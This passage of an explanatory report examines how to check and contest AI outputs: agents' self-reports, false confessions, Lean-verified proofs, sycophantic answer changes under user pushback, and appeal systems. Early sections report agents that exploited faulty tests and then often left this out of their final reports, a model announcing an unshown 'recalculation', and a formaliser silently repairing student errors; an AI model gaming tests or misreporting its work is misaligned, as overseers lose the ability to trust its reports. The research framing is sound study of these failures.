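*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared 44 versions of larger models on tasks where the instructions conflicted with the tests. By the study's corrected estimates, about 83% of agents' final reports pointed out the conflict when the agent hadn't cheated, but only about 51% did when it had. Even the 51% overstates how often agents admitted cheating, because a report could mention a faulty test without admitting that the agent had exploited it. Among agents that hadn't cheated, a keyword search found the conflict mentioned in 55% of reports from versions released before July 2026 and in 87% from later ones. Claude Opus 5 mentioned it in all 60 of its reports.

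A reviewer who has only an agent's own report may be unable to tell good work from defective work. *RAILS* (2026) gave nine AI judges reports on both kinds, worded so that nothing in the text distinguished them. One judge accepted 96.7% of the defective work. The strictest rejected all of it, but also rejected all the good work. When the paper's protocol allowed judges to approve work only if they had a required type of evidence beyond the agent's word, none of the nine approved anything defective. For the refund agent, such evidence might be the order system's record of the refund payment.

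### Confessions to things that didn't happen

False confessions are a problem too. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about faults that nobody had trained into them. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four of these, including making up citations, in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to the questions about each. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. The rates are rough because there were 40 questions per fault, but the difference between models is large.

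False confessions can also be detailed. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes one from a control model that had no hidden fault. The model "confessed" to specific, sinister-sounding goals about keeping users engaged and collecting data, and the wording of the question largely determined which goals it named. A chatbot asked "what are you hiding from me?" may likewise give a detailed but false answer.

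False confessions can outnumber true ones even when the rate of false confessions is modest. Suppose a model takes a hidden shortcut in 50 of 1,000 answers and confesses to 45 of them. If it also confesses falsely after 20% of the 950 honest answers, that adds 190 false confessions, and only 19% of all its confessions are true. If the false rate were 2.5%, it would make about 24 false confessions, and 65% of all its confessions would be true. A confession is therefore a good reason to open the log, but it can't prove an error without other evidence.

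### A proof nobody could read

Some outputs come with a check that doesn't depend on the model's honesty. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. A person who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 24 years to read it.

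Nobody had to. A small program called the kernel goes through a Lean proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things they had established:

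1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo that covered all 175,187 files and found that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The check also confirmed a much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, that appeared five days later.

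A machine-checkable proof is close to ideal for contestability, because sceptics can run the check themselves without asking Anthropic for records or trusting its account. They do need a computer with enough memory. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes running out of memory while trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and having to borrow a 500-gigabyte machine from Anthropic.

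Checkers can have faults too. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding bugs in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers have therefore added a checker that comes with a mathematical proof of its own consistency, and a second version in another programming language, so that one bug is unlikely to affect both. Breitner (2026), who created the checker with the consistency proof, reports in *Riemann con leche* not having seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. But Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that at least three "proofs" by an earlier model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had passed only because of a bug in software around the kernel. Such a result is equally unreliable whether or not the model meant to exploit the bug.

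### What the check leaves to people

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement. People have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant.

Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the check will pass.

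Such mistakes are common in machine translation. A pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean changed the meaning in some way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problems from five collections and their variants, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the computer could prove the statement defective, for instance because its conditions contradicted each other and so implied anything. Many of the collections overlap, so these counts aren't error rates.

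The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect because Mathlib already had a trusted statement of it. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, another huge theorem with a machine-checked proof, rests on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups. Sometimes the code never states the paper's main theorem, as with about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October 2026. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code covered the main theorem.

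For high-risk cases, Lean's manual recommends that someone trustworthy write the statement in a separate file and that a tool check that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. The person who wants the answer then has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying English explanation is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a GPT-6 model a true claim about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it supplied a correct proof with the right factors, so the check passed even though the written argument was wrong. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids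 move. For example, one estimate is stronger in the written proof than in the Lean code. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean check doesn't show it is right.

*LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students with proofs, translates their steps into the formal language Lean, which can hide errors the students need to see. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often it had fixed a small slip that Lean wouldn't accept, although it had been told to preserve mistakes.

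A check also does not explain why a theorem is true. Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide to the Riemann proof with the help of AI. The 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

The same limits would apply if the shop's refund agent had to attach a formal proof to each decision. The agent that refused the coat customer counted 35 days from the order date. A proof that 35 is more than 30 would pass any checker, but the refusal would still be wrong because the agent counted from the wrong date. A programmer could also mistranslate the rule into Lean, for example as "refund if 30 minus the number of days is at least zero", using natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers can't go below zero, so 30 − 35 comes out as 0, and the agent could prove that a customer is within the deadline however late they return the coat.

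## How models respond when a user questions an answer

A model that expresses no doubt about an answer may still reconsider when a user questions it. Suppose a chatbot tells a student that grant applications close on 1 March. She can quickly ask "Are you sure?", but many people accept a chatbot's answer without objecting.

When a user questions a date that a model has given her, the model may apologise and replace a right date with a wrong one, or it may repeat a wrong date. A model's cave rate is the share of right answers it abandons when questioned, and its correction rate is the share of wrong answers it corrects. A changed answer suggests that the original was wrong only if the model changes wrong answers much more often than right ones.

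Early research concentrated on caving, in which a model changes its answer because the user questions it. Caving is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten models questions from seven tasks and then challenged the answers with lines such as "Are you sure?" According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), the models changed 46% of their answers and became less accurate. The usual explanation is that people who rate answers during training sometimes prefer a model that politely backs down to one that gives a correct answer but seems stubborn, so models learn to back down.

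Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that counting how often a model changes its answers when questioned treats caving and correction alike. If a model started with many wrong answers, dropped them all and kept all its right ones, it would look unstable by that measure.

### When questioning raises accuracy

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both rates in four open models small enough to run on a laptop. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions, taken either from exams on many subjects or from school science. Lee then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without giving a reason. Each model wrote a reply and chose again. Lee varied how long the reply could be. A limit of 96 tokens allowed only a few sentences, while 1,024 tokens let nearly every reply finish.

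| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right at first | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, exams | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, exams | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, exams | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, exams | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
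| OLMo-2 7B, science | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

When the Qwen models had room to finish their responses, they corrected far more of their errors and changed correct answers to wrong ones about as often as before, or slightly more often. An objection therefore raised their accuracy in a longer exchange, though it had not helped in a short one. The small losses for Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2 could be due to chance.

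A simple rule explains the signs in the last column. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the correction rate and k the cave rate. Questioning every answer repairs (1 − a)c of them and spoils ak, so accuracy changes by:

(1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when c is greater than a(c + k), which means that questioning helps only if:

a < c/(c + k)

For Qwen3-4B on the exam questions, the break-even point is 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. The model started below that, at 66% accuracy, and gained 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057, or the 5.7 points shown in the table. OLMo-2 started the science questions at 76.6%, just above its break-even point of 74.2%, and lost a little accuracy.

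A model with the same two rates that started at 95% accuracy would lose about 11 points, because it would have few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil. Better models may have different rates, so this isn't a forecast for them. On the easier science questions, for example, Qwen3-4B caved on only 3.6% of its right answers, which raised its break-even point to 93%. A model that is right 95% of the time and repairs 43.2% of its errors must cave on fewer than 2.3% of its right answers for routine questioning to raise its accuracy.

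Making a model more stubborn is a poor way to stop it from abandoning correct answers, because it can also stop the model from correcting wrong ones. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to favour keeping an answer, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning first, so it may be easier to lower the first rate without lowering the second in a model that can reason before it replies.

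Users can also misread a reply if they stop reading too early. OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its full-length replies to the exam questions by conceding something to the user, but it abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. If the student's chatbot starts with "You're right", she still has to read on to see which date it gives.

### Errors that survive questioning

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found almost no repairs of this kind. Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 81 wrong. Tran then asked for each answer again and told the model to keep it unless it was sure of a mistake. The model repaired none of the 81 errors. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn repaired two, while asking in a fresh chat or offering the model the chance to abstain repaired none. The model abstained on 94% of the wrong answers but also on 62% of the right ones, so its abstentions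 were not a helpful warning. Supplying the correct answer repaired between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

The request to answer again discouraged changes, so it was a weak test of questioning. After a blunter message, "I think that's wrong", the model lost 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones. The cave rate was therefore 60% and the correction rate 15%, which puts the break-even point at 20%. The model's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%.

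In later tests on Llama, Mistral and a larger Qwen model, messages that didn't contain an answer each corrected fewer than 15% of persistent errors under Tran's main scoring method. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in two even smaller models, which abandoned about 42% of their right answers under pressure and corrected only 12% to 14% of their wrong ones.

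Giving the model the correct answer fixed so many errors partly because the model tended to accept whatever answer it was given. When Tran stated a plausible wrong answer, without saying that the model had made a mistake, the model abandoned 77 of its 119 correct answers. So if the student writes "I think it's 15 February", a model like this may well agree whether or not she is right.

The type of question probably explains much of the difference between Lee's results and Tran's. A model can work through an exam question again and find a mistake, but it can't work out a trivia fact it never learned. Multiple choice also makes a successful correction more likely, because a model that switches at random from a wrong option has a one in three chance of picking the right one.

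Reply length may explain some of the rest. Tran's models gave short answers, and their 15% correction rate after "I think that's wrong" is close to the 12.3% that Lee found for Qwen3-4B with short replies. Tran also tried school mathematics problems, where more working should help, but still asked for short answers, and asking again repaired only 14 of 188 errors. Neither study varied question type and reply length together, so this explanation is still a guess. A grant deadline is more like a trivia question than an exam question, so Tran's result is the better guide for the student unless her chatbot can look up the date.

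### Gentle and blunt objections

Larger models also give in when challenged, and the wording that makes them do so differs from one model to the next. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked several leading models of late 2025 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then challenged the same first answers with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The break-even points below come from applying Lee's rule to their counts.

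| Model | Objection | Right at first | Right answers lost | Errors repaired | Break-even accuracy | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | "Are you sure?" | 133 | 72 | 6 | 14% | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 | "You are wrong!" | 133 | 30 | 11 | 42% | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 131 | 9 | 10 | 68% | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "You are wrong!" | 131 | 93 | 11 | 18% | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Are you sure?" | 169 | 2 | 7 | 95% | 174 |
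| Gemini 3 Pro | "You are wrong!" | 169 | 14 | 11 | 81% | 166 |

GPT-5.2 lost more than half its right answers after the gentle question and far fewer after the blunt one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. A user who has learned how to question one model can't assume that the same wording will work on another.

A bare objection is also weak evidence that a model is wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that when an assistant disagreed with people, they pushed back 23.8% of the time if an AI judge considered the disagreement mistaken and 19.3% of the time if the judge considered it correct. By those figures, an objection is only about 1.2 times as likely when the assistant is wrong as when it is right. If an answer had a 5% chance of being wrong before the user objected, it has about a 6% chance afterwards. That increase may justify checking the answer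 again, but it is far too small to justify replacing it.

The newer models that Huang and Zhang tested vary just as much. The researchers asked eleven models whether the behaviour in short stories was morally wrong, then compared how often each model changed its verdict with and without an objection from the user. When the user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite verdict, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did without an objection. When the user wrote only "I don't think your answer is right", the increase was about 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict more often after the second message than after the first. Neither message had much effect on Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict twice in 24,000 trials.

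Those last two results are impressive, but because moral questions have no answer key, the results can't show whether either model would accept a valid correction. Huang and Zhang did test some of the other models on arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to an objection by writing out the calculation again, and when it did, it nearly always judged correctly whether the true value was larger or smaller than the number given. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any new working. In one case, it had correctly answered that a number would be smaller than 93.5 (the true value was 87). When the user claimed to be fairly confident that the number was larger, the model announced a careful recalculation, showed none of it, and gave 94.

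Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though its replies were slightly more often too discouraging or moralising. Giving in to users less often is an improvement, but without a figure for how often the model corrects its mistakes when challenged, a buyer can't tell whether it checks its answers or just repeats them.

### Claims that are hard to check

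Models seem to yield mostly when they can't check what the user is telling them. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) collected and graded 103,939 replies. Eight models from eight developers answered 200 questions with their reasoning modes switched off, and two did so again at maximum reasoning. Each conversation began with a neutral question, after which the user pushed a particular answer three times. When a question had a known answer, the user always pushed a wrong one, so the study measures how often models accept bad corrections but not how often they accept good ones.

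For logic puzzles, Yang and colleagues could measure exactly how hard a claim was to check. They used a program to find the smallest number of clues that would refute each wrong answer. Suppose the user insists that the Dane owns the dog. If one clue rules that out, the model can refute the claim at once, but if the contradiction appears only after combining twelve clues, the model has to do much more work.

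By the end of the conversation, the models had adopted the user's answer on 1.3% of simple facts and 6.4% of puzzles where one clue was enough. The rate was 29.7% on puzzles that needed 4 to 16 clues and 48% on those that needed at least 12.

Most of these concessions came from models that didn't have the right answer to begin with. On the harder puzzles, models conceded in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the problem and 35.5% when they couldn't. Yang and colleagues call the first kind of concession a flip and the second deference. Deference can mislead users because the model may sound convinced by an argument it couldn't judge.

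At maximum reasoning, neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a wrong answer on any reasoning question. With less reasoning, their rates on the harder puzzles had been 19.2% and 12.5%, respectively. Claude's fall is partly an artefact, because some of its replies to the largest problems exceeded the length limit and dropped out of the results. In the conversations with results at both reasoning settings, its rate fell by 7.8 percentage points.

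Reasoning helped less on questions with no verifiable answer. With reasoning off, the eight models endorsed 77% of the personal choices that users pressed them to support, ranging from 39% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Maximum reasoning made Claude Sonnet 5 more resistant to this pressure but had little effect on GPT-5.6 Luna.

The type of pressure made surprisingly little difference. The models conceded to plain repetition in 15% of conversations, slightly more often than to false appeals to authority, other fallacies or emotional pleas. Of the concessions that lasted to the end of the conversation, 84% first appeared after the user's first push.

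Yang and colleagues' figure for simple facts was 1.3%, far below the 65% of correct trivia answers that Tran's model gave up when shown a wrong one. Yang's later study used much larger models and asked about common facts, which may explain the difference. The lower figure is little reassurance to the student, because a local grant deadline is the sort of fact that even a large model may never have learned.

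A correct chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models under eight turns of pressure. When strong reasoners failed, most often their written reasoning stayed correct while their final answer changed to a wrong one. A user who reads only the final answer would miss the contradiction.

Arguments can mislead models more than bare insistence does. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by showing them a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. With reasoning modes off, the models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned about 23%. A user who pastes in a persuasive but mistaken forum post may therefore unintentionally lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

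### How to question an answer

These findings support a procedure for anyone who doubts a chatbot's answer, though researchers have tested some of its steps much better than others.

1. Ask for evidence, and leave room for a long reply. The student could ask which page gives the deadline and what the exact sentence is. For a calculation, she could ask the model to work it through again and switch on its reasoning mode if it has one. Lee tested longer replies, and Yang and colleagues tested maximum reasoning, and both helped on problems that a model can work out. Neither study tested a request for sources. Yang and colleagues recommend asking for evidence and competing arguments on open questions, but this is an inference from their results.

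2. Put the question again in a new chat without a preferred answer. "When do applications for this grant close?" is better than "Isn't it 15 February?" Yang and colleagues infer this advice from how often models gave way at the first push, and Tran's results show how easily a wrong suggestion can replace a right answer. A different date in the new chat would be a useful warning, but the same date is weak confirmation, since none of Tran's 81 errors disappeared in a fresh chat.

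3. If there are two rival answers, ask the model to compare them without revealing which is yours. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested this on eight models with multiple-choice questions. When both answers appeared side by side, the models switched to a correct rival 56% of the time and to a wrong one 31% of the time. When a user simply asserted "The answer should be C", the rates were 93% and 76%. The flat assertion repaired more errors, but it also spoiled far more right answers. The side-by-side comparison had the best balance of the methods they tried, though its lead over some of the others was small and the models are now old.

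4. Bring a source that contains the answer. Tran tested this with single sentences retrieved from documents. A sentence that contained the answer repaired 67% to 76% of persistent errors. One that didn't repaired at most 12% by the main scoring method, and it made models abandon between 22% and 70% of the answers they had got right. The student should therefore paste the line with the date in it, and not a general page about the grant. She should also stop there. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two models had complete evidence for the right answer in front of them, yet a user who insisted on something else still cut their accuracy by 12.6 and 32.9 points.

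5. Check outside the conversation before acting on the answer. None of these studies tested this step, but the case for it is strong, because a model that gives in to a user may be accepting a mistake. The student can read the deadline on the university's own page or ring the financial aid office. Once she has done that, she doesn't need the chatbot to agree with her.

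## Running an appeal and testing whether it works

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can check it elsewhere and ignore it, but the loan applicant needs a person with the power to overrule the bank's refusal. An appeal is the usual way to reach that person.

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) proposes modelling appeals against algorithms on Australian administrative law, which sets the rules for challenging government decisions. Like algorithms, government agencies make decisions out of public view, and Australia has refined its system for challenging them over 40 years.

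### From notice to remedy

Ideally, the bank contacts the applicant before it decides. Best practice in Australia is to warn people of a likely adverse decision and let them respond. She could then send proof that her old loan is closed, and there might be no refusal to appeal. If the bank refuses her anyway, its letter should explain how to ask for a review. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 245 of whom had chosen not to appeal. Some didn't know how, and others expected no reply.

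Time limits let an organisation close its cases, but when they are too short, people with good arguments miss them. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) found that people applying for housing assistance near Boston generally had 10 days to answer a letter from the housing authority. If the letter takes four days to arrive, they have six left to understand it, find help and collect documents. A fairer rule would set a short limit for objecting and a longer one for sending evidence. The organisation also needs a deadline for deciding the appeal, because otherwise it can keep its original decision in place by delaying.

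Lawyers call the right to bring an appeal "standing", and in Australia a person usually has it only if the decision affected them. Some systems define standing broadly. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), for example, lets people challenge a platform for leaving up a post they reported, as well as for removing their own. The act also lets platforms suspend people who keep filing baseless complaints. YouTube issued about 1.5 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog's tally of the platforms' own reports. Much of that may have been spam, but the rule can also deter people with real complaints.

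The organisation must also choose whether its decision takes effect during the appeal. For a refused loan, there is nothing to suspend. But if an agency cuts a claimant's benefits by €600 a month and the appeal takes 65 days, she is about €1,300 short by the time she wins. Continuing to pay claimants during appeals would encourage some to appeal just for the delay, though the agency could recover the money from those who lose. A platform has better grounds for keeping a post offline during an appeal if the post seems to incite violence.

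An appeal normally goes first to someone inside the organisation, which is quick and cheap, and then to someone outside. It shouldn't go back to the person who made the decision. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could do the review, and whether it would repeat the original result. If the bank reran its software on the same file, the file would still include the closed loan.

A reviewer who sees only the model's recommendation and a short summary has little basis for disagreeing with it. The reviewer's file should contain the applicant's objection, her documents and the data the software used. The bank should already have shown her that data.

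The grounds for reversal determine what the reviewer does with that file. In administrative law, merits review examines whether a decision was right on the facts, law and policy, while judicial review examines only whether the agency made it lawfully. A merits reviewer would remove the applicant's closed loan, recalculate her debt figure and approve her. A reviewer limited to the process would check whether the bank had followed its procedures and considered her evidence. If it had, the refusal would stand even though her debt figure was wrong.

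The two kinds of review also lead to different remedies. A merits reviewer can make a new decision, whereas a court on judicial review can only order the original decision-maker to decide again, and the result may be another refusal. Process review is still useful for faults that the facts of one person's case don't reveal, such as a human check that the bank promised but never carried out. An appeal system therefore needs both, and a bank that accepts only complaints about procedure excludes the most common kind of mistake.

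A successful appeal should also reverse the effects of the wrong decision. The claimant needs her missing €1,300 as well as her future payments. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that remedies should fix the rule as well as the outcome.

### Why reviewers agree with the system

Many policies rely on a human to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that most evidence suggests people can't do this reliably. Such policies can also give agencies a false sense of security about adopting an algorithm and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm it does.

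One reason is that people defer to an answer they have already seen. In Shaw and Nave's 2026 experiments, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73% of the time. Expertise only partly protects against this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and about 45%.

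Reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the system's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Radiologists who recorded their judgment first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. For appeals, less agreement with the AI when it is right is probably acceptable, because a second opinion is of little use if it depends on the first.

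An appeal reviewer does have one advantage over the officials Green has in mind. The applicant's objection points to a possible mistake and may come with proof, so the reviewer doesn't have to search the whole file for one. But the reviewer needs time to read the objection. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial suggested by software before signing it off. Cigna disputed the account. Those were first decisions, but appeals can be rushed too. A reviewer who has to close 60 appeals in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each.

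Reviewers who are allowed to reverse a decision can still find it easier to uphold it. If reversing takes a manager's approval and a page of reasons, while upholding takes one click, a busy reviewer will tend to uphold the decision. Requiring written reasons for both outcomes would remove some of that bias.

Independence is harder to study, because organisations rarely send similar cases to both insiders and outsiders. American health insurance offers a rough comparison.

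### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In 2024, private insurers covered about 33 million of its members through Medicare Advantage. Nearly all of these members need the insurer's approval in advance for some treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the official data.

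| Stage, 2024 | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 52.8 million | – |
| Denied, fully or partly | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Reversed, fully or partly | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

Appeals therefore changed only about 9% of denials. The four-fifths overturn rate can't be applied to the other denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. KFF also points out that some overturned denials may have been correct given what the insurer had at the time, because the doctor supplied missing paperwork later. When the health department's inspector general examined a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019, 13% were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. That error rate is serious, but far lower than the overturn rate on appeal.

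Reversal rates are also hard to compare between insurers. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials, while Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene might make worse initial decisions, judge appeals more generously, or receive more incomplete requests. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed only 1.6% of denials, so its reversal rate is based on very few cases.

The latest figures, for 2025, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The 67% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80.7%, because it leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, and KFF weighted each plan by its membership. Insurers had to publish only percentages, so one that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received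 none.

The same data can be used to compare independent and internal review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, where insurers reversed 47%, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, where they reversed 43%, have no automatic outside review. The inspector general's suggested explanation is that insurers review their denials more carefully when an outsider will check them. That is plausible, but the three markets cover different people and treatments, so independent review may explain only part of the gap.

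None of these figures measures how often AI is wrong. KFF reports that insurers increasingly use AI in these decisions, but the data don't separate the requests AI handled from the rest. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with such technology.

### Appeals against platforms in Europe

The DSA lets users complain to the platform for free and then take the dispute to an independent body. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

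That average combines very different results across platforms. For the second half of 2025, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, and platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of them. YouTube reversed 9.6% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Results also depend on who complains and about what. HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse, tested how platforms handled reports of illegal content. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a parliamentary question by Arimont (2026), says the group's success rate in internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025.

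A reversal at the independent stage may not mean that anyone looked at the case. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions by that independent body in the year to March 2026. The decisions took 65 days on average.

| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Disagreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
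| Found for the user by default because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it reviewed. Counting defaults as well would raise the figure to 88%. Defaults probably also account for much of the blog's tally for all such bodies, 85.5% against the platforms, so that tally is probably weaker evidence of bad moderation than it looks. Defaults were most common in disputes over account suspensions. The Centre got to review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes, and it disagreed with the platform in only 35% of the ones it reviewed.

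A win by default is also weak, because Appeals Centre Europe's decisions don't bind platforms, and the Centre lacks consistent data on whether platforms follow them. Its reviewers are independent, but they can't restore an account or make a platform hand over the content.

AI's share is as unclear here as in health insurance. Platforms have to file a record of each moderation decision in a public database and publish summary reports. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) announced the first reports in a common format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared them with 630 million database records from eight platforms and found problems with the data from all eight. It also cites earlier studies in which X, Facebook and Instagram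 reported a great deal of fully automated moderation in their summaries but recorded the decisions in the database as not fully automated. Nobody can calculate a separate reversal rate for AI decisions from data like these.

### Help for people with little power

The Medicare figures show that most people don't appeal, but not why. Karusala and colleagues looked for reasons by interviewing 44 applicants, case managers, lawyers and officials. The applicants were seeking either housing assistance near Boston or land deeds near Chennai, India.

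Boston's housing authority denied priority status to a woman who had immigrated from El Salvador. She won her appeal because a case manager understood the denial and guided her through the process, but she still didn't know why the authority had denied her. Asked whether she would appeal again, she said no: "I don't wanna bother anybody". She needed someone she trusted to persuade her that appealing was acceptable, so a clearer explanation or a simpler form would not have been enough.

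Lawyers helped by turning people's stories into arguments the authority would recognise. A tenant facing the loss of her housing might apologise and promise it won't happen again. A lawyer would instead give the authority information it can act on, such as that she is in treatment for anxiety and depression and that her doctor will review her medication.

Near Chennai, officials sometimes claimed they had never received an application. Coordinators from a local charity got round this by having the official sign and date a copy at each follow-up visit. Families also feared retaliation. Residents of one village said its leader had moved them down the housing list because they hadn't supported him in an election. Writing to officials as a group was safer than complaining alone.

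The study suggests some inexpensive changes. An agency can let applicants name a case manager to receive copies of every letter, and its forms can ask whether they want an advocate to contact them. The study also shows that early warnings can go unanswered. The Boston authority gave applicants a chance to respond before it denied them over a criminal record, but few did, and a senior official wondered whether the letters had arrived. One employee waited a couple of extra days before sending a denial to a homeless shelter, where people didn't check their mail regularly. A written rule would give the same extra time to applicants whose files other employees handle.

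Neither place used algorithms for these decisions. The researchers also recruited many of their Boston participants through lawyers and case managers, so they would have met fewer people who had appealed alone or given up without help. But an AI system wouldn't stop letters from getting lost or make people less afraid of officials, and it could produce decisions that even the case manager can't explain.

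### Auditing the decisions nobody appealed

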